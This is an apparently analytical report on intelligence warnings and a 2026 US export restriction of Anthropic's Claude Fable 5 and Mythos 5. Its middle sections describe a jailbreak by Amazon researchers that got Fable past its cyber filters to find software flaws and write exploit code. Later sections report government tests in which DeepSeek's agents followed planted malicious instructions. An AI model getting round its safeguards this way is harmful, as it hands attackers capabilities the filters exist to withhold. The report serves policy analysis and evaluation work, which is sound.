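Releasing the intelligence did not prevent the war, but it probably made Russia's pretexts less believable. On 18 February the leader of the Russian-backed separatists in Donetsk announced an emergency evacuation in a video, and journalists soon found from its metadata that he had recorded it two days earlier. The warnings also gave governments time to prepare. Britain began flying anti-tank weapons to Ukraine in January, and Western governments agreed on severe sanctions within days of the invasion. It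 is impossible to tell how much of that agreement came from the published intelligence and how much from the shock of the invasion.

Publishing intelligence to stop a war was an old idea. In the telegram of October 1973, Marwan suggested that news reports showing Israel knew the plan might make Egypt call off the attack, and the head of the Mossad proposed considering the idea. With only hours left, there was little chance to find out whether it would work. Egypt depended on surprise, so publicity might have worked better against Sadat than it did against Putin, who had massed his army in full view.

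### Explanations of why warnings fail

The political scientist Richard Betts (1978) argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* that major failures come mainly from leaders' psychology and less from analysts missing the relevant data, since leaders often hear correct estimates and dismiss them. He also thought that no reorganisation could abolish failure, because the evidence is ambiguous and every remedy creates new problems. For example, always preparing for the worst would prevent some surprises but cause constant alarms.

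His claim about leaders fits these cases only loosely. In 1973 Israel's analysts gave ministers a wrong estimate, so the ministers had no correct one to dismiss. The Agranat Commission cleared the defence minister for that reason and recommended removing Zeira. In 2001 Bush received no estimate to accept or reject. The French doubts about Ukraine came from French intelligence itself. Zelensky is the closest match, since he had heard a correct estimate and publicly played it down, partly to protect the economy.

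Betts could reply that analysis and decisions influence each other. Israel's leaders shared their analysts' low opinion of Arab armies, so they had no reason to question the estimate. This is convincing, but the same argument would explain almost any failure.

His doubts about reorganisation are better supported. The Agranat Commission recommended that the Mossad and the foreign ministry build up their own analysis to challenge the directorate. Israel nevertheless misjudged Lebanon badly when it invaded in 1982. The Mossad had become too close to its Lebanese Christian allies to judge them objectively, and the directorate was reluctant to contradict it, so having a second assessor did little good.

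In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), the intelligence scholar Erik Dahl compares successful attacks with foiled ones. He finds that prevention requires precise, tactical warning and a decision-maker who is receptive to it. Dahl argues that officials say they want broad strategic warnings, but that such warnings rarely create urgency.

August 2001 seems to support Dahl, since the president received a broad warning and did little. But that summer's warnings about attacks abroad were also vague, covering half a dozen countries, and they led to extensive action. The difference may be in what the recipients could do. A military command can raise its alert level on a suspicion, while domestic agencies were told only to be vigilant. A Strategic Studies Quarterly review of Dahl's book makes the related point that military commanders are used to acting under uncertainty, and that Dahl does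 not examine this difference between his cases.

The other two cases also complicate Dahl's argument. Marwan's warning in April 1973 was specific but wrong, at least about the date. His warning in October was specific and Meir acted on it at once, but it came too late for Israel to mobilise properly. Details such as a date often become available only when little time remains. The warnings about Ukraine were about as specific as warnings get, but several allies did not believe them. Dahl would say that those allies were not receptive, but this explains little unless there is some way to tell who is receptive before seeing whether they act.

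*Warning about war* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2020) treats a warning as an attempt to persuade, whose success depends on the type of conflict, the political context and the relationship between the source and the recipient. Meyer and his colleagues studied Rwanda, Darfur, Georgia and the 2014 Ukraine crisis, and they object to the habit of blaming leaders for not listening. According to King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019), Meyer suspected that earlier writers had exaggerated how good the warnings were and underrated how hard it is to know whom to believe.

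The relationship between source and recipient explains much of what happened in 1973. Elazar had taken the threat in May more seriously than the directorate did. Betts reports that after that alarm proved false, Elazar complained that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers. Zvi Zamir, then head of the Mossad, later said he had been wrong to report the May date on incomplete information. Defense News' *40 Years Later* adds that the false alarm helped sceptics dismiss the better warnings in October as disinformation.

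The book appeared before the invasion of 2022, so that case is a fair test of its argument. The case supports it, since allies who had reason to distrust US intelligence after Iraq gave it less weight, even though it was unusually good. Still, with so many factors to choose from, it is easier to explain a reaction afterwards than to predict one. Of the three accounts, this one seems the most useful for AI because it focuses on whether the government trusts whoever reports the test result.

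### How accurate ordinary forecasts are

People study surprise attacks because they were disasters, so these cases are weak evidence of how often intelligence analysts are right. The best evidence on that is a Canadian study, *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014), which checked 1,514 forecasts that 15 government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. In 94% of cases, the analysts gave a probability above 50% to something that happened or below 50% to something that did not. Their forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best experts in a study by Philip Tetlock.

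The analysts' stated probabilities were off by about 13 percentage points on average, mostly because the analysts were too cautious. When they said 75%, 90% would usually have been more accurate. They were more cautious on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policymakers. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017), a follow-up study, found the same pattern in 2,013 forecasts that the analysts had expressed in words.

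These figures call for caution. Mandel and Barnes left out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because the outcomes were ambiguous, though the scores remained good when they included those with rough values. Barnes also ran the division whose work he was scoring. In a different comparison, *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* found that a prediction market was, on average, about 11 percentage points closer to the truth than intelligence reports.

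Analysts can also have a high overall score and still miss the events that matter most. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950 and rejected his colleagues' predictions of war every year. He was wrong only twice, at the start of each world war, which gave him a success rate of about 96%. The Canadian forecasts were a much harder test, since roughly half of the predicted events happened, but a strong average there does not show that the same analysts would have foreseen a surprise attack like the one in October 1973.

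Few other governments could produce such figures, because most intelligence organisations do not track how accurate their forecasts are (Mandel and Irwin, 2021, *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*).

### How far the record carries over to AI

The intelligence record is a good guide to how governments receive disputed warnings, but not to how often AI evaluators will be right, because intelligence work and AI evaluation differ too much.

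Evaluators have one large advantage because a capability is easier to test than an intention. They can test whether a model can break into a network without having to judge what anyone intends to do. In 1973, Israel knew Egypt's forces and plan of attack in detail but misjudged whether Sadat would use them. The French made the same kind of mistake about Putin before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

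Intentions still matter in the threat assessment, when a government asks who would misuse the model. Its position is then closer to that of the United States in August 2001, when officials knew that bin Laden wanted to attack but not who would do it or how.

Governments can also misjudge capabilities. US officials were right that Russia would invade Ukraine, but many expected Kyiv to fall within days. They had counted Russia's forces correctly but misjudged how those forces would perform against Ukrainian resistance. UK AISI's cyber ranges have a similar weakness because they contain no human defenders.

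Evaluators can also repeat their tests. A second team with access to the same model can test it within weeks, whereas US officials bombed the Al-Shifa factory on the basis of one soil sample. Repetition exposes accidents and careless work, but not problems that both teams overlook. It also does not help if nobody notices that a test never took place, as with Zeira's listening equipment, or that a filter was off, as on Anthropic's contractor platforms. Officials who receive a reassuring result should check that someone ran the test and that the equipment was working.

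A company can respond to claims about its AI model in ways that Iraq could not. Iraq's denials about the aluminium tubes were nearly worthless as evidence, whereas a company can give testers the model, show them its logs and let them test a repaired safeguard. If it refuses, that is weak evidence against it, since companies also have trade secrets to protect. A company can also sue or lobby, which rarely works for a foreign target. This protects the company against a government's mistakes but may also delay a justified restriction.

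The biggest disadvantage of AI evaluations is that the assessors may have a stake in the result. Intelligence agencies have interests too. Israel's directorate had promised to give warning in time, so admitting doubt would have meant admitting that it might not keep that promise. But the US Energy Department had no commercial stake in its assessment of the tubes, whereas an AI finding may come from the model's maker, a competitor or a company that has invested in one of them. The intelligence record offers no guide to how heavily to discount such a source, but dismissing it altogether would be a mistake. King Hussein also had a motive, since he hoped his warning would push Israel into peace talks, yet the warning was true, and officials could have checked much of it against photographs of the Syrian front. Similarly, somebody without a stake should try to reproduce an AI company's claim about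 a rival.

AI testing bodies are also at a disadvantage because their assessments can go out of date in a few months. The conception took roughly a year to go out of date, as Sadat changed his plans and new missiles arrived. Many of the Canadian analysts had spent years studying the regions they made forecasts about, and no AI testing body has a comparable record yet.

One benefit of the fast pace is that forecasts about AI can be scored quickly. If a testing body forecast that an open-weight model would match a particular closed model on cyber tasks within seven months, ministers would know by then whether the forecast was right.

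## The US restriction of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government limited the release of a frontier model for the first time. It acted because of a finding that the model's developer, Anthropic, and many security experts disputed. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. By the night of 12 June it had switched off Fable for every customer, along with Claude Mythos 5, the version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Fable returned on 1 July.

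The public evidence is lopsided. Anthropic has published two long statements, while most of the government's case comes from unnamed officials talking to reporters. Amazon, whose researchers made the finding, has said almost nothing.

### From release to shutdown

Before the release, Anthropic's staff, the US government, UK AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours looking for ways around Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities, though Anthropic expected someone eventually would. Mythos 5 went only to partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that defend important software.

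Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned a jailbreak his researchers had found in Fable when he spoke to White House officials about another matter on Thursday 11 June. The officials urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day, adding that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every leading developer's models. Amazon had already told Anthropic about the jailbreak. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

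Other accounts of Jassy's call differ, and Mowshowitz collects several in *The Once And Future Fable #3*. The Financial Times reported that Jassy spoke to officials on Friday, and about frontier models in general. If his warning was general, restricting one company's models was an odd response. A White House official, however, told Wired that the call was about Fable. An anonymous source told Mowshowitz that the White House had asked Amazon to test the model.

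The two sides also disagree about what happened on Friday morning. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", with no further details.

At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving access to either model to anyone abroad or any foreign national in the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. When its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Lutnick that this meant the model could not stay available, Lutnick replied, "That's the point," according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Mowshowitz. Both models were offline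 by about 10 p.m.

Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday 16 June. On 26 June Lutnick allowed organisations on an approved list to use Mythos 5 again. He removed the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

### What the researchers found

Amazon's researchers had got Fable to do security work that its filters were meant to pass to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable found several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Officials saw this as a route to the abilities of Mythos, which can find unknown flaws and link them into a complete attack. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, argued that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon is serious by definition, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*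 (2026).

Anthropic replied that weaker models could do the same things. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tried, including GPT-5.4 and the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic described the bypass as minor. It said it had deliberately set Fable's filters to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and that the technique had only unblocked requests within that margin.

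Anthropic's first statement, on 12 June, was less complete than its second. It described the findings as a small number of known, minor flaws and did not mention the exploit code. Anthropic may not have had all the evidence by then, since it complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence. But an official who later learned about the exploit code could reasonably have felt that the company had played down the problem.

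Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, appears to be the only outside expert who has read Amazon's paper. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used published flaws and flaws they had planted, and that turning the model's output into test scripts took several manual steps. She thought the model had only done what defenders ask of it every day. Anthropic gave her the paper, but she told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her (quoted in Willison 2026).

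More than a hundred security experts asked the government to lift the controls, according to Techzine. Their letter is a good guide to their views on the policy, but it is weak evidence about the finding because Moussouris says the colleagues who signed it with her had not read the paper.

Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is the strongest public evidence that the alarm was false. It shows that the researchers had demonstrated no uplift over models that people could already use, but it doesn't rule out that the technique could provide some. A task that even Haiku 4.5 can do is too easy to reveal whether someone has gained access to Mythos's abilities. Amazon's test would probably have had the same result whether the technique unlocked a little of the model's ability or most of it.

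Mowshowitz proposed a better test, using real, unpatched software with a flaw that Mythos had found and exploited but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Without knowing where the flaw was, one group of testers would try to exploit it using Fable and Amazon's technique, and another group would try with the two weaker models. If the Fable group did no better, the government could dismiss the alarm. He expected that result because an attacker would still have to do the hardest part of the work alone. That seems likely, but neither side has published such a test.

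### Whether Anthropic refused to act

Sacks wrote on 13 June that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and had imposed the controls "reluctantly" after he refused. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that Anthropic's first position was that the bypass was not a real issue and it would do nothing about it. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

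Both accounts may be partly true. Anthropic did keep the models running past the 90-minute deadline, and it said publicly that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product. But nobody could have repaired the filters in 90 minutes. The repair the government eventually accepted took more than two weeks, so withdrawing the model was in practice the only way to meet the demand to fix or withdraw it by mid-afternoon.

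Mowshowitz thought the government's claim was nonsense but still believed that Anthropic should have taken Fable down while it argued. That would have been prudent, because a few days offline would have hurt the company much less than what followed, and the administration would have lost its main complaint.

Officials also said that Anthropic had failed to honour an executive order of 2 June, which asks developers to share new models with the government up to 30 days before release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the order is voluntary and explicitly avoids a licensing system. The testing process the order calls for did not exist yet. Anthropic says the government explicitly approved the release of Fable. Officials do not seem to have made public any objection from before 9 June.

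### Who decided, and on what evidence

Lutnick acted at Trump's direction, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Jassy had warned Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the threat to banks. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Bessent and other White House officials made the decision and that Trump approved it soon afterwards.

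The Commerce Department's fullest first-hand account came in July, when Jeffrey Kessler, the head of its export-control bureau, appeared before a House committee. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the department had evaluated the risks of spreading the model. When members asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said that was the job of another part of the department, CAISI.

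This is hard to reconcile with other accounts. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI was only peripherally involved. CAISI seems to have tested the model a few days before the shutdown, and its head was reportedly briefed on the model's technical abilities, but the tests appear to have had little influence. An official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it was clear that the issue needed attention. Nobody has said publicly what those tests were or whether they included weaker models for comparison.

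Comparing Fable with other models was the most important check, and it was easy to do. Anthropic says it had found by Friday night that GPT-5.5 could match what the report showed. In the dispute over Iraq's aluminium tubes, the CIA never properly compared the tubes with those used in Iraq's own rockets. The US government may have made a similar mistake about Fable, although its unpublished tests could show otherwise.

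On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick requesting the evaluations behind the decision. They also asked whether other models had the same capability and what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Officials would normally settle those questions before issuing such an order.

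### The other reasons for the restriction

Lutnick justified the restriction by citing a rule about military-intelligence uses of US technology, but he did not explain which of these uses Fable or Mythos made possible. Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the security concern.

An unnamed official gave Axios a different reason on the day of the shutdown, saying the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. If that was the aim, it did not matter much whether Anthropic could repair the filters. Axios later reported that officials did not see other models as national security threats because those models were less capable than Mythos. This answers the complaint that the government was treating Anthropic unequally, but only if Amazon's technique gave Fable's users the abilities of Mythos.

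The bypass also does not explain why the order covered Mythos 5. That version already had its cyber filters lifted, and Anthropic gave it only to vetted partners, so a way around Fable's filters did not make Mythos more dangerous. Both versions are the same underlying model, so officials may not have wanted to control one without the other.

An earlier dispute over access to Mythos is a better explanation. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive Mythos Preview, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company. Wired identified it as SK Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. US officials suspected the company of ties to China, which SK Telecom denied. Anthropic cut off its access when the government asked, but officials had begun threatening export controls. Herrera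 and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency controls before Fable came out. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* notes that Amazon's executive chairman, Jeff Bezos, owns the Post.

When Lutnick partly lifted the controls on 26 June, he wrote that his department had evaluated "diversion risks", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). In export control, diversion means a product reaching someone who should not have it. His use of the term suggests that the dispute over partners was part of the reason for the restriction, though Anthropic says officials never raised Chinese access to Mythos when they discussed the jailbreak.

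The administration also had a political quarrel with Anthropic. Sacks had accused the company of scaring people to win regulation that favoured it. Early in 2026 the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose" without exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The administration then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which it had never done to a US business, and Anthropic sued.

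Sacks and a White House official said that the June decision had nothing to do with the quarrel with Anthropic. But Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, wrote two days after the shutdown that every passing day showed he had been right to throw the company out, according to Fortune (2026). The quarrel makes it more likely that officials assumed the worst from an ambiguous report and gave Anthropic little time to answer. It doesn't prove that they invented the threat, and some of them, including Bessent, had recently helped to repair relations.

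Amazon's interests are less clear. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells access to Claude through its cloud service, so it stood to lose from the shutdown. Its warning therefore deserves more trust than the same warning from a rival would. However, Amazon also has reasons to want the government's goodwill, especially if the White House had asked for the test. An Amazon spokesperson said that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that it does not share the details.

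### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a single company that it now needs a licence for something that did not require one before. Kessler told the House committee that such letters do not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, and that no interagency review had taken place.

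The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to apply export controls to both AI models and access to them. Applying them to Fable is difficult because the model never left Anthropic's control. A user in Paris or Seoul who sends a prompt to Anthropic's servers gets an answer but never receives the model's weights. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes what crosses the border as access to a capability, whereas export law deals with possession of a technology.

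If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". But it is doubtful that answering a prompt releases the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release if it does not reveal the technology.

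The government's best reply is that a rival can distill a model by asking it a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. The same essay answers that engineers can also laboriously reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules on deemed exports exclude finished programs. The argument is weaker for Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights, since giving them that access probably is a release.

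The rule Lutnick cited covers military-intelligence users from certain countries, including China and Russia, but he applied it to foreigners from all countries. He also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and the House members asked whether he had held the consultation and given the public notice that they believe this law requires. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

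No court had ruled on these questions when the controls ended. A company called Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June, but Anthropic complied. Mowshowitz's explanation is that Anthropic would probably have won in court, but suing would have ended any chance of a settlement with the White House. A legally doubtful order can therefore be as effective as a legally sound one, at least for a few weeks.

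### How the controls came off

Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access, according to Transformer. Anthropic's engineers arrived hoping to show that they had already solved the problem. A US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA judged the first changes inadequate, and that agency heads approved the models one by one after further work.

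Anthropic responded with a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

This is the only public account of CAISI's view of the safeguards as a whole, and it comes from the company whose models CAISI was testing. It is somewhat hard to reconcile with the official's account, although testers could think highly of the safeguards and still want one gap closed. It is harder still to reconcile with Kessler's suggestion that CAISI's assessment led to the controls, if CAISI thought the original safeguards were so strong. CAISI could clear this up by publishing its results, but Transformer reports that the administration stopped it from publishing model assessments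 in June.

Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, to report significant jailbreaks quickly, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a scale for rating how severe a jailbreak is. Lutnick said in a public post that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", Gold reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. The word "approve" fits poorly with the voluntary system the government had just set up.

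### A false alarm or a useful precaution

On the public evidence, the alarm about the bypass was probably false. Many testers had failed to find a broad way around the safeguards, weaker models could do everything the technique demonstrated, and the one independent reader of the paper thought it was harmless. If so, the restriction prevented almost no harm, because an attacker could get the same help elsewhere. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) makes this point about GPT-5.5, which the government did not restrict.

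The case for the restriction starts from the fact that officials did not know this on 12 June. They knew that Anthropic itself considered Mythos too dangerous for general release, and that only filters kept Fable's users from its abilities. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* argues that if people could easily bypass those filters, the danger could be large enough to justify intervention with any other technology. A respected company with money at stake had told officials that someone had bypassed the filters. A reversible step with little downside could have been justified even if officials thought the claim was probably untrue.

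The restriction was lifted in less than three weeks, and Anthropic came out of it with a stronger filter and closer ties to government testers. The threat of similar letters may also make other developers cooperate. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit their models if they ignore the executive order. Later in June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 when the White House asked.

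But the restriction had significant drawbacks. Anthropic says it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people. Glasswing's partners lost access to Mythos while they were using it to find flaws in important software, before attackers had anything as good. The administration refused Britain an exemption, and Mowshowitz points out that the order also shut out UK AISI, one of the bodies that had tested the safeguards. Alex Stamos, a security expert who helped write the open letter, said companies were signing backup contracts with foreign suppliers because they no longer trusted access to American models.

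The benefits are also smaller than they look. The new filter mainly blocks a technique that seems to have given attackers nothing new, and it makes Fable less useful to defenders. Moussouris had predicted this trade-off, and in July she was still complaining that the safeguards slowed defenders down. Some of Anthropic's promises were to continue work it was already doing with the government. Earlier access to models and faster reporting of jailbreaks are more valuable, but the government could have negotiated for those without a shutdown.

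A narrower restriction would have kept most of the protection. Officials could have asked Anthropic to suspend only Fable for three days, told the company what they had found, and used the time to run a test like the one Mowshowitz proposed. If the test found nothing, the false alarm would have done about a sixth as much harm as an eighteen-day shutdown, and less still because Mythos would have stayed available. A roughly six times lower probability of danger would therefore have been enough to justify the order. Lutnick instead imposed the controls on both versions "until further notice", without saying what would end them.

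Officials say Anthropic rejected every milder request on Friday morning, but Anthropic says it first heard of the problem at 1 p.m. If the officials are right, they had a reason to impose a restriction, though not to include Mythos or leave out an end date. If Anthropic is right, the officials hardly tried anything milder. Phone records and emails could show which account is correct, but neither side has released them.

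The episode may also discourage companies from reporting bypasses to the US government. An engineer at Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues were joking that their company had "snitched". A company that finds a worse flaw in a model it sells or has invested in may decide to tell only the developer, because it now knows that one call to the government could take the model off the market within a day.

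## Government responses to other disputed findings in 2025 and 2026

The controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came roughly a day after Andy Jassy's call to Scott Bessent. Governments responded to other disputed findings more slowly or more gently, even where the evidence was much better.

### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale. Anthropic said that in a few weeks the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, many of them critical, in every major operating system and web browser. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic also published a 244-page account of the model's abilities and risks, its first for a model that was not commercially available.

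Anthropic gave technical details for only some of the flaws, so outsiders had to take much of the claim on trust. Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*, a law firm's commentary, notes that governments clearly thought they needed independent verification, despite the disagreement over the model. Britain could provide it quickly because UK AISI had early access to the model and had been running the same kinds of cyber test since 2023, which let it compare Mythos Preview's results with those of earlier systems.

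AISI published its results the same month. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. On a range called The Last Ones, it completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial equipment. But AISI pointed out that the model got stuck on the ordinary IT sections of that range, so the failure is poor evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

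These tests confirmed a narrower claim than the one in the headlines. AISI saw the model find and exploit flaws on its own, but only after testers had given it access to deliberately flawed networks and told it to attack. AISI did not check the thousands of flaws in real software. Tom Quinn, writing for the technology site Digit, concluded that the matter was still unsettled because AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. That is a fair reading of what AISI tested, though poorly defended networks are also worth protecting.

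The dispute over whether the ability was unique lasted longer. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* (2026) reports that AISI had already cut its estimate of the doubling time for cyber tasks from eight months to 4.7 when Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both "substantially exceeded" the faster trend. If two companies beat the trend within weeks of each other, general progress is a more likely explanation than a discovery only Anthropic had made.

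US government figures published in July support the doubters on general hacking puzzles but contradict them on building exploits, which is the more worrying skill. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 71% on 285 capture-the-flag challenges and Mythos Preview scored 66%, a gap small enough to be chance. On ExploitBench, where a model gets a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and has to build the most powerful attack it can, Mythos Preview scored 57% and GPT-5.5 scored 41%. Mythos Preview also lost its lead on The Last Ones, which four publicly released closed models had completed by late July.

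No government whose response is on record ordered Anthropic to do anything about Mythos Preview at this stage. AISI advised organisations to install security updates promptly, control access and keep comprehensive logs. Bessent was leading the response in Washington. GovWin's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors* (2026) reports that Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying an order under which models that might create vulnerabilities would be released once proven safe, "just like an FDA drug".

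The order President Trump signed on 2 June, eight weeks after Anthropic's announcement, was much milder than that, since it asked developers to share their models voluntarily. It also directed the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to speed up the defence of civilian federal networks and help operators of critical infrastructure get defensive tools, including frontier models. IANS Research's *CISA Moving Quickly to Implement New AI Executive Order* (2026) quotes CISA's acting director promising federal agencies access to some AI platforms within days.

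The mild response was reasonable. Anthropic had already limited access to the model, so an order to do the same would have prevented almost no harm, and a government could contribute mainly by helping defenders. The finding may also have improved the company's position for a time. GovWin reports that in April the administration was reconsidering its ban on federal use of Anthropic's products. A court had suspended parts of the ban in March.

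### GPT-5.6, June 2026

In late June, less than three weeks after the letter that took Fable offline, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the White House's request. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* adds that OpenAI reportedly agreed to give the US government the right to approve certain customers.

The hold seems to have lasted weeks rather than months. When the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July, a major coding leaderboard already included GPT-5.6, ranked just below Kimi K3.

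A request like this imposes little burden and is easy to withdraw, so by the reasoning about action thresholds it needs only modest evidence. But approval rights over customers are close to a licensing system, and a company that agrees to them informally gets no written reasons and has no decision to challenge in court. The agreement is also hard to call voluntary, because a competitor had just lost its newest products for refusing, or at least for not agreeing within 90 minutes.

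Foreign governments noticed how easily Washington could interrupt access to American models. At a G7 summit lunch in June with Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, President Macron of France warned that if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight, both the American companies and the economies that depended on them would suffer.

### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI has evaluated Chinese models since 2025, when the administration instructed it to do so in its AI Action Plan. Its results are the longest public series of government evaluations of any group of models.

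| Published | Model | CAISI's main finding |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | Three DeepSeek models | Behind the best US models on almost every benchmark |
| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | The most capable Chinese model so far, but behind the US leaders |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months behind overall |
| 8 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Similar to a US model 6 months older overall, and to one 4 months older on cyber tasks |
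| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3, tested with UK AISI | Well below the latest US models on cyber tasks |
| 17 September 2026 | GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | The most cyber-capable open-weight model to date |

The political framing was strongest at the start. In *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, a press release from NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The report did contain serious findings, but they were about weak safeguards. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. Software agents built on it were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted in their work. On cyber tasks, the best US model solved over 20% more than the best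 DeepSeek model, so US models had the more dangerous abilities at that point.

#### How CAISI measured DeepSeek V4 Pro

For V4 Pro, CAISI used nine benchmarks in five domains: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined the scores with item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. The method gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

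p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task.

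DeepSeek rated V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI (2026) rated it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. They disagreed mostly because they had chosen different tests. V4 Pro nearly matched the leading models in mathematics, but it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting software in another programming language. A developer cannot train its model on a private test, by accident or on purpose, and CAISI had committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. CAISI also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it had set up the model correctly.

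The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* objects that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and that a private firm's index shows a steady gap between the US and China while CAISI's chart shows a widening one. Concern about an agenda is fair given Lutnick's statement. But CAISI also reported that V4 Pro cost less than a comparable US model on five of seven benchmarks, after finding in 2025 that DeepSeek's models cost more than US ones. CAISI could have left out the newer result if it were intent on discouraging customers.

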